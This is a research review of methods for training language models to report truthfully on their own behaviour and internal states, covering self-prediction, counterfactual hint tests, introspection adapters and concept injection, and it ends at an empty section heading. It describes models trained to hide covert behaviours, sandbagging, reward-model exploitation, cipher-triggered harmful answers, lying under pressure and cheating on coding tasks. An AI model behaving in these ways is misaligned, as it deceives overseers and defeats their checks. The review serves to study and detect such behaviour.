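To test this, trainers would hold out whole categories of question. They might teach the model to report its uncertainty and its performance on tasks, then test it on what it represents internally and what influenced its answers. If it did well, they would finally ask about its desires, where nobody can score the answers.

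The most favourable evidence comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. The true answer and the model's answer are the same on those questions, so a probe could learn to track either one.

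The test used hard questions with Bob in the prompt, where Bob's answer differs from the true one. The best type of probe recovered 75% of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's false answers and one trained on true answers. So the probes had mostly learned to track the truth, although nothing in their training data required it. In two subject areas, the gap was too small for the share recovered to mean much. In the others, the share ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text.

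This supports premise 4, but under favourable conditions. The models had learned most of the correct answers long before a short extra round of training taught them Bob's mistakes. Such a probe is also too simple to simulate a person by itself. It could do so only if the network had already computed what a person would say, whereas a language model can compute this while writing a self-report.

Experiments that train models on easy questions and test them on hard ones give mixed results, even when every label is correct. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

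Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, and split each dataset into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, until some models did worse than they had without training. Difficulty for models also had little to do with difficulty for people, so trainers may misjudge how far they are asking a model to generalise.

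Part of this failure may come from the training method, since Kordi and colleagues had models copy correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that plain copying didn't help models go from easy to hard versions of a task, while all the other methods tested, including reinforcement learning, did. But training on one form of a procedure gave almost no benefit on another form, or even made results worse, unless the training followed a special two-stage schedule. Going from "Which item decided this file?" to "Do you mind being shut down?" seems closer to a change of form than a change of difficulty, and it is a much bigger change than any in these experiments.

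A model may also carry over the wrong habit. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on easy comparisons of numbers and then used it to judge which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. The probe did worse when the prompt also said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, and so did methods that use no labels. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning instead.

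Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that may stand out to a model more than truth. A reporter that tracked those beliefs would be a human simulator. The researchers also mixed maths problems with statements of political values, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give confident answers on the maths and uncertain ones on the values, but none did so reliably. Questions about a model's feelings may have no definite answer either, and a trained reporter could answer them with the confidence it learned on checkable questions.

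### Separating inward evidence from human text

Perez and Long thought a model might fall back on human writing when the questions became unfamiliar. One of their remedies is to filter out training documents that contain words such as "feel" or "consciousness", so that the model has fewer human answers to copy. This would remove a great deal of ordinary text, from poems to psychology textbooks, and the model might no longer be able to discuss feelings at all. To limit these problems, developers could leave such text until late in training and save a copy of the model before training on it.

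An easier option is to tag the text. During training, every passage would begin with a label indicating whether it might distort self-reports. "I am in pain" and "AI assistants are never conscious" would both get the warning label, while "Paris is in France" would get the safe label. Evaluators would always put the safe label in front of their questions. Perez and Long don't expect this to work perfectly, since both kinds of text train the same parameters. They would also discard any example from human feedback in which the model makes a claim about its own feelings, so that raters neither reward nor punish such claims.

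Their control experiment tries to measure how much introspection adds to the model's answers. Trainers would teach two versions of a model to answer factual questions truthfully, but only one would be trained on questions about itself. The other would get similar questions that require no introspection, such as "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" instead of "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" Evaluators would then ask both versions whether they have desires.

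If p is the probability that the self-trained version says yes and q the probability for the control, the odds ratio is

[ p / (1 − p) ] / [ q / (1 − q) ].

With p at 60% and q at 30%, the ratio is 1.5 / 0.43, or about 3.5. Perez and Long interpret a ratio above 1 as introspective evidence that the model has desires, and a ratio below 1 as evidence against it.

That reading is too generous, because training on self-questions teaches more than introspection. A critic of the proposal pointed out online that a model trained to treat questions about "you" as questions about computer hardware might deny being conscious because texts rarely describe hardware as conscious. The ratio would then fall below 1 without any introspection. A better control might be a model trained on the same questions about "you", but with answers that are true of a different model. It would learn the same way of talking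 about itself, but not how to answer accurately about itself. Any remaining difference between the two versions would be better evidence of introspection, though still not proof that the answer about desires is true.

### The objection that only the uncheckable cases matter

Some critics of introspection research doubt that checkable questions are worth studying. One argued in an online discussion that a science of introspection looks intractable without ground truth, and that only the cases without it are important. The critic also noted that many checkable tasks have a shortcut. A model asked how it would answer a question could run a copy of itself and report the result, but it could not use a copy to learn whether it suffers.

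Researchers who defend the work reply that ground truth gradually becomes harder to get and more disputed as questions approach goals and feelings. Evaluators can still sometimes gather imperfect evidence about a model's goals and average it over many questions. The defenders add that other ways of studying a network share the problem. Researchers who analyse activations almost never have the true explanation to compare theirs with, so they often end up improving their methods until the explanations look plausible.

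The critic is right about the shortcut but wrong that only uncheckable cases matter. The rejected loan applicant needs a true answer to a question that the auditor can check, and no bank will rerun every file by hand. The comparison with other methods is also fair. It doesn't make self-reports more reliable, but it is useful mainly because it suggests that evaluators combine methods. Mallen and colleagues observe that a new source of information can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing ones, provided it makes different mistakes. A human simulator doesn't meet that condition because it makes the same mistakes its evaluators would have made without it.

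## Training on what the model actually does

The easiest ground truth to collect about a model comes from running it, or from running it again with one thing changed, as in the auditor's counterfactual test. A computer can do thousands of these runs overnight, and several groups have turned the records into training data. Their models become more accurate about themselves, but researchers disagree about whether the models learn to introspect or only learn how they usually behave.

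### From a prompt to a training example

Binder and colleagues started with short prompts, such as one asking for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. They ran the model and recorded its answer, "Togo", then picked out a simple property of it, such as its second letter, "o". In the training example, they asked what the second letter of the model's response would be if it got that prompt, and gave "o" as the correct answer. The model had to reply at once, without writing out the country first. They asked for a property because a model asked only for its response could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and answer the original prompt.

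Labelling a counterfactual question takes two sets of runs. Suppose the loan model declines a file in nine of ten runs, but in only two of ten after the auditor changes the postcode. The question "Would another postcode have changed your decision?" then gets the label "yes". If the model still declines the file in nine of ten runs when the auditor raises the income instead, the same question about income gets the label "no". Training on these labels penalises a human simulator, which would answer "no" about the postcode and "yes" about income.

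These labels don't require anyone to judge why the model declined, so they avoid the mistake of the bank's staff who wrote "income" without checking. They can still be wrong. When a model is almost evenly split between two answers, chance can easily shift the result of ten runs by 20 percentage points. Errors can also arise when the output is free text instead of "approve" or "decline", because another language model usually has to judge whether the behaviour occurred.

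### Two models trained on the same facts

Binder and colleagues trained models on 30,000 such examples from six datasets and tested them on six others. Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

That gain could come from facts in the examples rather than from introspection, so the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. This is the outside-observer test from psychology, except that the observer gets thousands of records of the subject's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly in 48.5% of cases, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's in 31.8%. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. General ability can't explain the lead, since each model predicted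 its own behaviour better than the other model did. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had a lead of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

The trained models' predictions also reflected their second and third choices. Each training label recorded only the most likely answer, yet Llama's predictions for a task about animals roughly matched the full distribution of its answers. Its average error fell from 23.0 points before training to 8.7 after, while a different model trained on the same labels reached only 21.3.

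In a further experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples about itself. This changed its behaviour on other prompts too. Where its behaviour had changed, it predicted the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour should have predicted the old behaviour more often than the new.

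The models succeeded only with short answers. They couldn't reliably predict the third word of their output or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also failed to detect when their own answers were biased towards an opinion, which is close to what the auditor wants to know about postcodes. Training didn't consistently improve their results on tests of broader self-knowledge or on tasks where copies of a model had to coordinate.

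### Whether the model only rephrases the question

Critics objected online that the trained models may have learned to ignore the hypothetical. A model would then treat "If you were asked for the next country, what would the second letter of your response be?" as "What is the second letter of the next country?" It would work out the country, then the letter, without using any information about itself. It would still predict its own answers better than another model could, because it would only be giving those answers in a different form.

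Binder and colleagues suspect that something like this does happen, and call it self-simulation. The network computes what it would answer, then computes a property of that answer, before it writes anything. They replied to critics that the second step is not trivial, that untrained models fail at it, and that the result is a fact about the model that an outsider could not learn from the same data.

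The critics are probably right that the mechanism is self-simulation, but that would still rule out a human simulator for these questions, since the answer comes from the model's own computation and not from what people expect. Self-simulation could even help with loans, because a model that can work out what it would decide if the postcode were different can report whether the postcode mattered. But it only reveals outputs, not what the postcode represented in the network. Another critic noted that a model able to consult its own answer should score far above 50%, so the ability is weak even for outputs.

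### Finding surprising behaviour and its causes

Reports of second letters are easy to score but have no practical use. Most later work has used hints planted in the prompt, which is closer to explaining a decision but still involves one known cause and one expected effect. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on hints had previously carried over only to similar tests, such as another format of hint. It cites a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 points on hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

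Their own method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for causes that nobody planted. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect up to 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out surprising behaviour.
3. Let that model act as an investigator, which edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
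4. Have a separate judge check whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a line of code that picks a random number using a function called with "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, but the function multiplies by the first number and adds the second, so it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The names had misled it, even though it had traced the arithmetic correctly a few lines earlier. Removing the rest of the program made no real difference to the error rate (about 93%, compared with 87% before).

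Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the behaviour's rate rose or fell by 50 percentage points or more after the edit, and as false if the change was no larger than 15 points. They discard everything in between. Renaming the inputs moved the rate by about 83 points, so the claim about renaming is true, while the claim about the rest of the program is false. The false claims are all ideas that the investigator found promising enough to test, so they are good training data against a human simulator, which would tend to accept whatever sounds plausible.

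The researchers trained two models on claims about their own behaviour. Each model saw one of its earlier responses and a claim about it, and answered "yes" or "no". Qwen3-8B, with about eight billion parameters, was trained on 36,824 examples from investigations by Claude Opus, which cost about $26,000. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, was trained on 40,368 examples from its own investigations of itself. If only the small model had improved, it might simply have absorbed knowledge from a stronger investigator.

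### Yes-or-no predictions and open-ended explanations

The trained models did better on two hint tests, though their training did not target hints. In one test, a user described a personal conflict and gave an opinion on who was in the wrong. In the other, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's answer. In every case, the model had followed the hint and was asked whether its answer would change without it. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" before and after training.

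| Model | Hint | When the hint had mattered | When it hadn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam cue | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam cue | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the small model attributed its answer to the hint almost every time. Training taught it to distinguish hints that had changed its answer from those that hadn't, very well for opinions but only partly for exam cues. The large model almost never attributed its answer to the hint, and even after training it missed 89% of the opinions that had swayed it. Its probabilities ranked the cases better than its answers suggest, so part of the problem was that its threshold for answering "yes" was too high. The exam results may also somewhat overstate how well the models can report their own behaviour.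 When a hint hadn't mattered, the model's answer was more likely to be correct, so a model could do fairly well by judging whether the answer was correct, without considering its own past behaviour.

Both models also improved on claims from new investigations, including ones that used artificial conversations from a testing tool called PETRI. On these claims, they roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts but had no training on either model's behaviour.

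A yes-or-no answer helps only if someone has already thought to ask about the postcode. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to answer "why did you do that?" with a full report of causes and supporting experiments, copied from the investigations. This training carried over to the hint tests in only one case. The large model's accuracy at saying whether the hint was responsible rose from 0.59 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and Opus scored 0.64.

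The small model went from almost never mentioning the user's opinion to saying it had influenced the answer in 84% of the cases where it had and 82% of those where it hadn't. The model had apparently learned that a good explanation names something in the prompt. It had replaced one stock answer with another, and an evaluator who counted only how often it admitted the influence would have mistaken this for honesty.

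The reports also failed a test like the one Mayne and colleagues used, in which a second model reads an explanation and predicts what the first will do on an edited prompt. Reports from the trained models helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The earlier study had found that explanations helped, but it used tidy tables of facts, whereas CHIVE uses odd behaviour in long conversations. The format of the training reports may have made matters worse, because they cite measured rates, such as an error rate falling from 87% to 3%, and a model that copies this format without measuring anything presents guesses as findings. The trained models did name the trigger more often in cases with a single clear one, but the same pipeline had written both the training reports and the test.

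### When an outsider does just as well

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained both on the same number of claims about Llama. Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the reverse was also true.

The training still raised accuracy on questions where plausible answers were often false, so the models were no longer just giving the human answer. But they may have learned only general patterns in their own behavior, which any capable model could learn from the same records. The loan model, for example, might learn that when it rejects applicants with good payment records in certain districts, the postcode is usually the reason. It would then correctly say "postcode" about the applicant who earns 31,000, but so would an outside model that had studied the auditor's files.

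The bank could therefore train a separate model on the same records and question that model instead. The result matters most for the hope that truthfulness will carry over to questions nobody can check, because knowledge about loan decisions doesn't include whether the model minds being shut down.

The null result doesn't prove that the models lack privileged access. Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanation on hints with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, since Binder's group found an advantage on simple properties but none on hints. Alternatively, a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can benefit from any internal signal, which would take more data when the behaviours are so varied.

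### A separate role for the reporter

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to act as an observer in addition to its usual role as an assistant. The observer shares the assistant's network and activations but answers questions about the assistant in the third person, and the assistant never sees those answers. Trainers can therefore reward the observer for accuracy alone, while the assistant keeps the behavior it learned from human raters.

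Some of the training questions were multiple-choice. The correct option described what the assistant would do, and the wrong ones came from four other models' responses to the same prompt. A chatbot could plausibly say any of them, so knowing what people expect of chatbots helps little. Other questions came from CHIVE's method, but the observer had to give a probability instead of "yes" or "no". The penalty was the square of the observer's error. If the behaviour occurs in 30% of runs, the penalty is 0.25 for an answer of 80% and 0.01 for an answer of 40%.

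The researchers then tested the observer on problems it had not trained on, such as detecting whether the assistant had changed its view to please a user, lied under pressure or cheated on a coding task. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a case with the behaviour higher than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average AUROC |
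|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training in the assistant's own role | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row is weaker evidence for privileged access than it appears, because those two models did much worse than the outside model that had no such training. They may have been poor at the task already, or the training may have suited them badly. The lead of about 0.08 over the untrained outsider is a safer estimate of the advantage, though it combines the effects of sharing a network and of the training data. Letting the observer reason before answering didn't help. Reinforcement learning raised its score in that mode from 0.719 to 0.823, still below its score when answering immediately.

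### When training makes the labels out of date

All these methods face label drift, meaning that training can change the behaviour the labels describe. If the loan model stops using postcodes while it learns to report their influence, its reports can match the labels perfectly and still be false.

Rerunning every test as training goes on would keep the labels up to date, but it takes a lot of compute. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that this may often be unnecessary. They asked Qwen3-8B how its answer to an exam question would change without a hint. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the label is "would change to B". If the trained model now answers B either way, the label is out of date, and the true report is "would not change".

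When the trained model's current behaviour differed from its old behaviour, its explanations matched the current behaviour 79% of the time, even though every label described the old behaviour. The figure was 82% for judgements of personal conflicts and 63% for explaining when a stated user role would make the model refuse a request. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling.

It depended on how they trained the model. Their loss has two parts:

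loss = explanation error + λ × change in behaviour

The first part of the loss penalises explanations that differ from the labels. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the model for moving away from its original answers to ordinary questions. With λ at 1, the model still gave its original answers both with and without the hint in about 86% of cases. With λ at 0, that fell to about 54%, and the model's explanations described its original behaviour more accurately than its current behaviour.

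To test whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the drifted one. It got 78.5% of the explanations right, the same share the drifted model got when explaining the original. The drifted model did better when explaining itself. The researchers also copied activations from one prompt to another and measured how the answer and the explanation changed. The changes had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 before training. So the explanation seems to use much of the same computation as the answer.

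Neither a human simulator nor a learned picture of the old model could produce this result, because both would stay the same while the behaviour changed. This is the best evidence so far that training on ordinary records can tie a self-report to what the model currently does. The model may still be simulating itself, though. To say what it would answer without the hint, it only needs to answer the question again while ignoring the hint.

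### The conditions for coupling

Training can work even when some labels are wrong or describe a different model. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues relabelled the data at every step so that a chosen share of labels matched the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when at least 70% matched and collapsed at 60%. Those runs used five times the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. At the usual rate, wrong labels did much less damage. They also trained Qwen entirely on labels describing Llama, which matched Qwen's own on 53% of questions. Qwen still explained itself better than it explained Llama, but its accuracy on itself fell from 88% to 69%.

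Their general explanation is that the labels must stay close enough to the model's behaviour throughout training. One of their own experiments counts against this, because at higher learning rates the model's advantage in explaining its current self grew even as it drifted further from its labels. Coupling also disappeared when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on to the network, unless the add-on was fairly large. They found no effect when its rank, which sets its size, was 80 or below.

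The CHIVE models used LoRA with a rank of 64, so their training may have been too light to produce coupling. That can't be the full explanation, because the observer did well with a rank of 32. Karvonen and colleagues tested a penalty on behavioural change, which kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost fixed but didn't improve its predictions. They find this unsurprising, because a model that relies on a learned picture of itself gains little from staying the same.

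Coupling also extended to behaviour that the explanation training never covered. Guo and colleagues taught a model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, such as which label a fictional crystal should get, while training it to explain its answers to real exam questions. The model then explained the effect of hints correctly for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had learned and 79.8% of new ones. When the researchers added friendly dialogues of a kind known to make models more sycophantic to the training, the explanations changed along with the behaviour. A developer could therefore run explanation training alongside other training and use the model's reports to notice side effects.

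Each of these models learned to explain only one kind of influence. The method also needs behaviour that varies. A well-trained model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever role the user claims, so the label is almost always "would not change", and the model can learn to give that answer regardless of the input. A training set with no distinguishing questions has the same problem.

### Building explanations without true labels

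An auditor who tests only the postcode and income will miss a decision that turned on a word in the applicant's cover letter. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a suspect in advance. They blank out each word of the input in turn and measure how much less likely the model's answer becomes. If x is the input, ŷ the model's answer and w a word, the influence of w is

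p(ŷ given x) − p(ŷ given x without w).

Suppose the loan model gives "decline" a probability of 0.90. Removing the postcode lowers this to 0.40, and removing the income figure lowers it to 0.70. The postcode's influence is therefore 0.50 and the income figure's is 0.20, so the constructed explanation names the postcode.

Doi and colleagues claim only that these explanations are more likely to be faithful than what the model says unaided. They built 50,000 explanations for each training run on two versions of Tulu-2, an older open model. The explanations came in three styles, in which the model had to name the most important word, blank it out, or change the text so that its answer would flip. An explanation passed if the corresponding edit changed the model's answer. On a task of judging the sentiment of short messages, about 34% of the smaller model's constructed explanations that named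 the most important word passed, compared with 12% of its own.

After training, the smaller model's score in that style rose from 12% to 30%. The larger model's score at rewriting a message to flip its answer rose from 30% to 60%. Most other combinations of task and style also improved, but a few got slightly worse. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead helped little or not at all, so the improvement came from the explanations. Training in one style also helped with the others, which suggests that the models learned more than a fixed wording.

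The scores are still low, partly because the test is harsh. Removing the most important word may not change the answer, and two words may each be enough to produce it on their own. The examples are also poor at exposing a human simulator. In "I hate waking up early", the constructed explanation is "hate", which any reader would have guessed.

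## Training and testing with planted traits and internal measurements

The auditor can rerun the loan model to find out that the postcode changed its decision, but not how the network used the postcode or what state the network was in. To get ground truth about such things, researchers either plant something in a model, so that they know the right answer before they ask, or measure the network's activations and train a model to state the result. Planting also makes distinguishing questions easy to write, because researchers can choose a trait that nobody would expect.

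### Tendencies and preferences learned from examples

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a broad tendency, such as taking or avoiding risks, and then asked the models to describe themselves. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy, although neither the training examples nor the prompt stated those tendencies.

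A person who saw only the question would give the same answer for a risk-seeking model as for a cautious one, so human simulation can't explain why the two models describe themselves differently. But Plunkett and colleagues raise the possibility that training on bold choices also teaches a model to use bold words about itself, whether or not those words are connected to how it decides. This is hard to rule out when the trait has only two values.

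Their own experiment planted numbers instead. They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a condo. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each one. The character picks the option with the higher score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where a is the amount of an attribute and w its weight. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and 20 for quiet. Between a noisy condo with high ceilings and a quiet one with low ceilings, he takes the quiet one by 20 to −60. Most people would guess that a buyer likes high ceilings, so this is a distinguishing question.

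The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 such choices without stating the weights. The weights the models learned, estimated from 5,000 new choices, closely matched the planted ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily each attribute counted. They then trained the models to report the planted weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

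| Correlation between reported and real weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, guessed by a copy without the planting | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary weights for new characters, before training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary weights for new characters, after training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

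The outside observer's score, in the first row, is close to zero, so common sense can't explain the reports about planted weights. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own decision weights is about 0.80.

The last two rows matter more for ordinary use because nobody planted those weights, but they are weaker evidence. A model choosing a cereal for a character it has no training on probably relies on common sense, which an outsider could also use to guess the weights. The experiment compared the models only with their earlier versions, so training may have taught them to turn sensible guesses into better numbers. The results in every row could also reflect learned facts about the characters, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", rather than knowledge of how the network decides. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test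 whether the models introspect.

### One adapter for hundreds of altered models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in several hundred versions of the same model, mostly Llama-3.3-70B. One version mentioned tidal pools in any context, another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and another played down fire risks. The researchers then trained a single LoRA add-on, the introspection adapter, across these versions. With the adapter attached, a version should describe its own behaviour when asked about unusual characteristics. A second round of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones.

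The adapter and the questions are the same for every version, so a stock answer about badly behaved chatbots would be the same as well. Reports that differ correctly between versions must therefore depend on the altered network.

The hardest test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of concerning behaviour, such as covertly serving one country's interests. Their makers had also trained them not to admit the behaviour, and the adapter had never trained on models like them. An AI investigator questioned each model using one extra tool, such as the adapter, and submitted ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 59% of cases with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads the network's internals. Ten guesses gave the investigator many chances to be right by luck, but it had ten with every tool, so the adapter's six-point lead is a fairer measure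 of what it adds than the 59%.

The adapter also worked on nine models trained to answer harmful requests written in a cipher and behave normally otherwise, a kind of corruption someone could introduce through a developer's training service. With five guesses per model, the adapter identified the models' failure to refuse 57.8% of the time. It never mentioned the cipher, which had appeared during training only in the users' messages and not in the replies the models learned to produce.

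Another model had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases in the networks that score chatbot answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. It admitted to exploiting 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores, which was the aim behind all 52 behaviours. Each of the adapter's training examples had described a single behaviour, so the adapter had no practice in naming a common cause.

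False reports are a serious problem. Shenoy and colleagues tested for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. With the adapter, two models that sandbagged reported it in 33.0% of their responses, but models that didn't sandbag made similar reports in 15.8% of theirs. Suppose one model in ten sandbags and an auditor takes one answer from each of 1,000 models. The auditor would get about 33 true reports of sandbagging and 142 false ones, so only 19% of the reports would be true. Asking each model many questions and comparing the rates would help. Still, training on sandbaggers seems to have given the adapter a stock confession that it defaults to when no better answer is available.

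Auditors of real products usually want to know about traits that predate any adapter. To imitate this, the researchers trained adapters on a model that already had a planted behaviour, and left that behaviour out of the adapters' training data. The model's answers then reported the behaviour 8% to 10% of the time, compared with never without an adapter and 22% to 26% when the behaviour was planted after the adapter's training. In a conference abstract, Shenoy and colleagues call such results "faithful introspection". The preprint's abstract uses the more cautious "self-description", which better fits a method with this many false reports.

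### Adding a concept to the activations

A trained behaviour is a lasting change to the network. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic instead planted a temporary state, in the experiments he described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The method, concept injection, starts by finding a list of numbers that stands for a concept such as bread:

v = activations on prompts about bread − activations on neutral prompts

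While the model reads a different prompt, the researchers add these numbers to one layer:

new activations = old activations + α × v

where α sets the strength. The prompt explains that experimenters inject a "thought" on half of the trials, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. In Lindsey's 2025 results, the best Claude model both detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

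The text is identical with and without the injection, so a pure human simulator would answer the same way in both cases. If a model detects injections without false alarms, that is therefore good evidence that its answer depends on the network's state. Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence, because a model with the concept of bread added to its activations tends to talk about bread, and may do so without having recognised anything about its own state.

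*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) separated detecting an injected concept from naming it in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Qwen's detection rate peaked at 53.9%, with injections at layer 30. Its naming rate peaked at 13.9% in different runs, with injections at layer 70. Both rates exclude incoherent answers, which strong injections often cause. Neither model claimed an injection when there was none, in 30 control runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Zero false claims in 30 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

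When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, the wrong answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model could identify the injected concept even roughly, its mistakes should resemble the right answer, for example "cake" for "bread". "Apple" seems to be Qwen's default word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word.

Three more experiments point the same way:

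- The researchers put the concept word into the model's earlier reply, so that it said "Bread." instead of "Ok." This raised Qwen's naming rate by up to 17.7 points and its detection rate by up to 11.4.
- When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, Qwen's detection rate barely changed. Mentions of the right concept fell sharply for injections in the later layers.
- In Qwen's answers, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct ones came later, after 15 to 43 words depending on the layer.

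Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices. One self-report can thus contain a part that depends on the network's state and a part the model made up. For example, if a model says "Yes, I detect a thought about apples" when a different concept was injected, it is right that there was an injection but wrong about which concept it was.

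Even the detection results need careful interpretation, because an injection can make a model more likely to say "yes" in general. With injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. The researchers therefore concentrated on layers where these rates differed. Even there, at one setting, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it gave any of these other answers, so the effect holds at those layers, but part of the raw detection rate comes from a bias towards "yes".

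Another study suggests that a model's answers can carry some information about what was injected. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and measured how much its answers revealed about which one. They measured 0.61 bits, or 1.05 bits after the model had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give about 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection makes its concept more likely to come up even without recognition, and that this design doesn't clearly separate the two. Their objection seems right, so the evidence that models can detect an injection is firmer than the evidence that they can identify its concept.

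### A trained habit of saying no

The document in that study also raised detection itself from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. So the model had a signal it was not using by default. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in runs where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection, but the last layers suppressed this signal.

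Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how this works in Gemma3-27B. Features just after the injected layer respond to disturbances in many directions. They switch off later "gate" features that otherwise promote the answer "No". Naming the concept relies largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from naming.

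The ability to detect injections comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B published a copy of the model after each training stage. Training on example dialogues didn't help, and the ability appeared only after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, even though nobody had trained the model to report on itself. The pairs could be about any subject, but swapping the better and worse answers made the model detect injections worse than chance.

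Post-training also appears to hide the ability. Macar and colleagues suspected that training a model to deny having thoughts also suppresses true reports, so they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a bias vector, a small set of added numbers, raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the training, without increasing false alarms.

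An assistant's "no" can therefore be a trained response that overrides a signal inside the network. Šekrst feared that ratings would train assistants to give a denial regardless of the facts, and this is a measured case of that. The experiments don't show that denials of feeling are false, because they tested for a known injection and nobody has planted a known feeling.

### Training a model to state measurements

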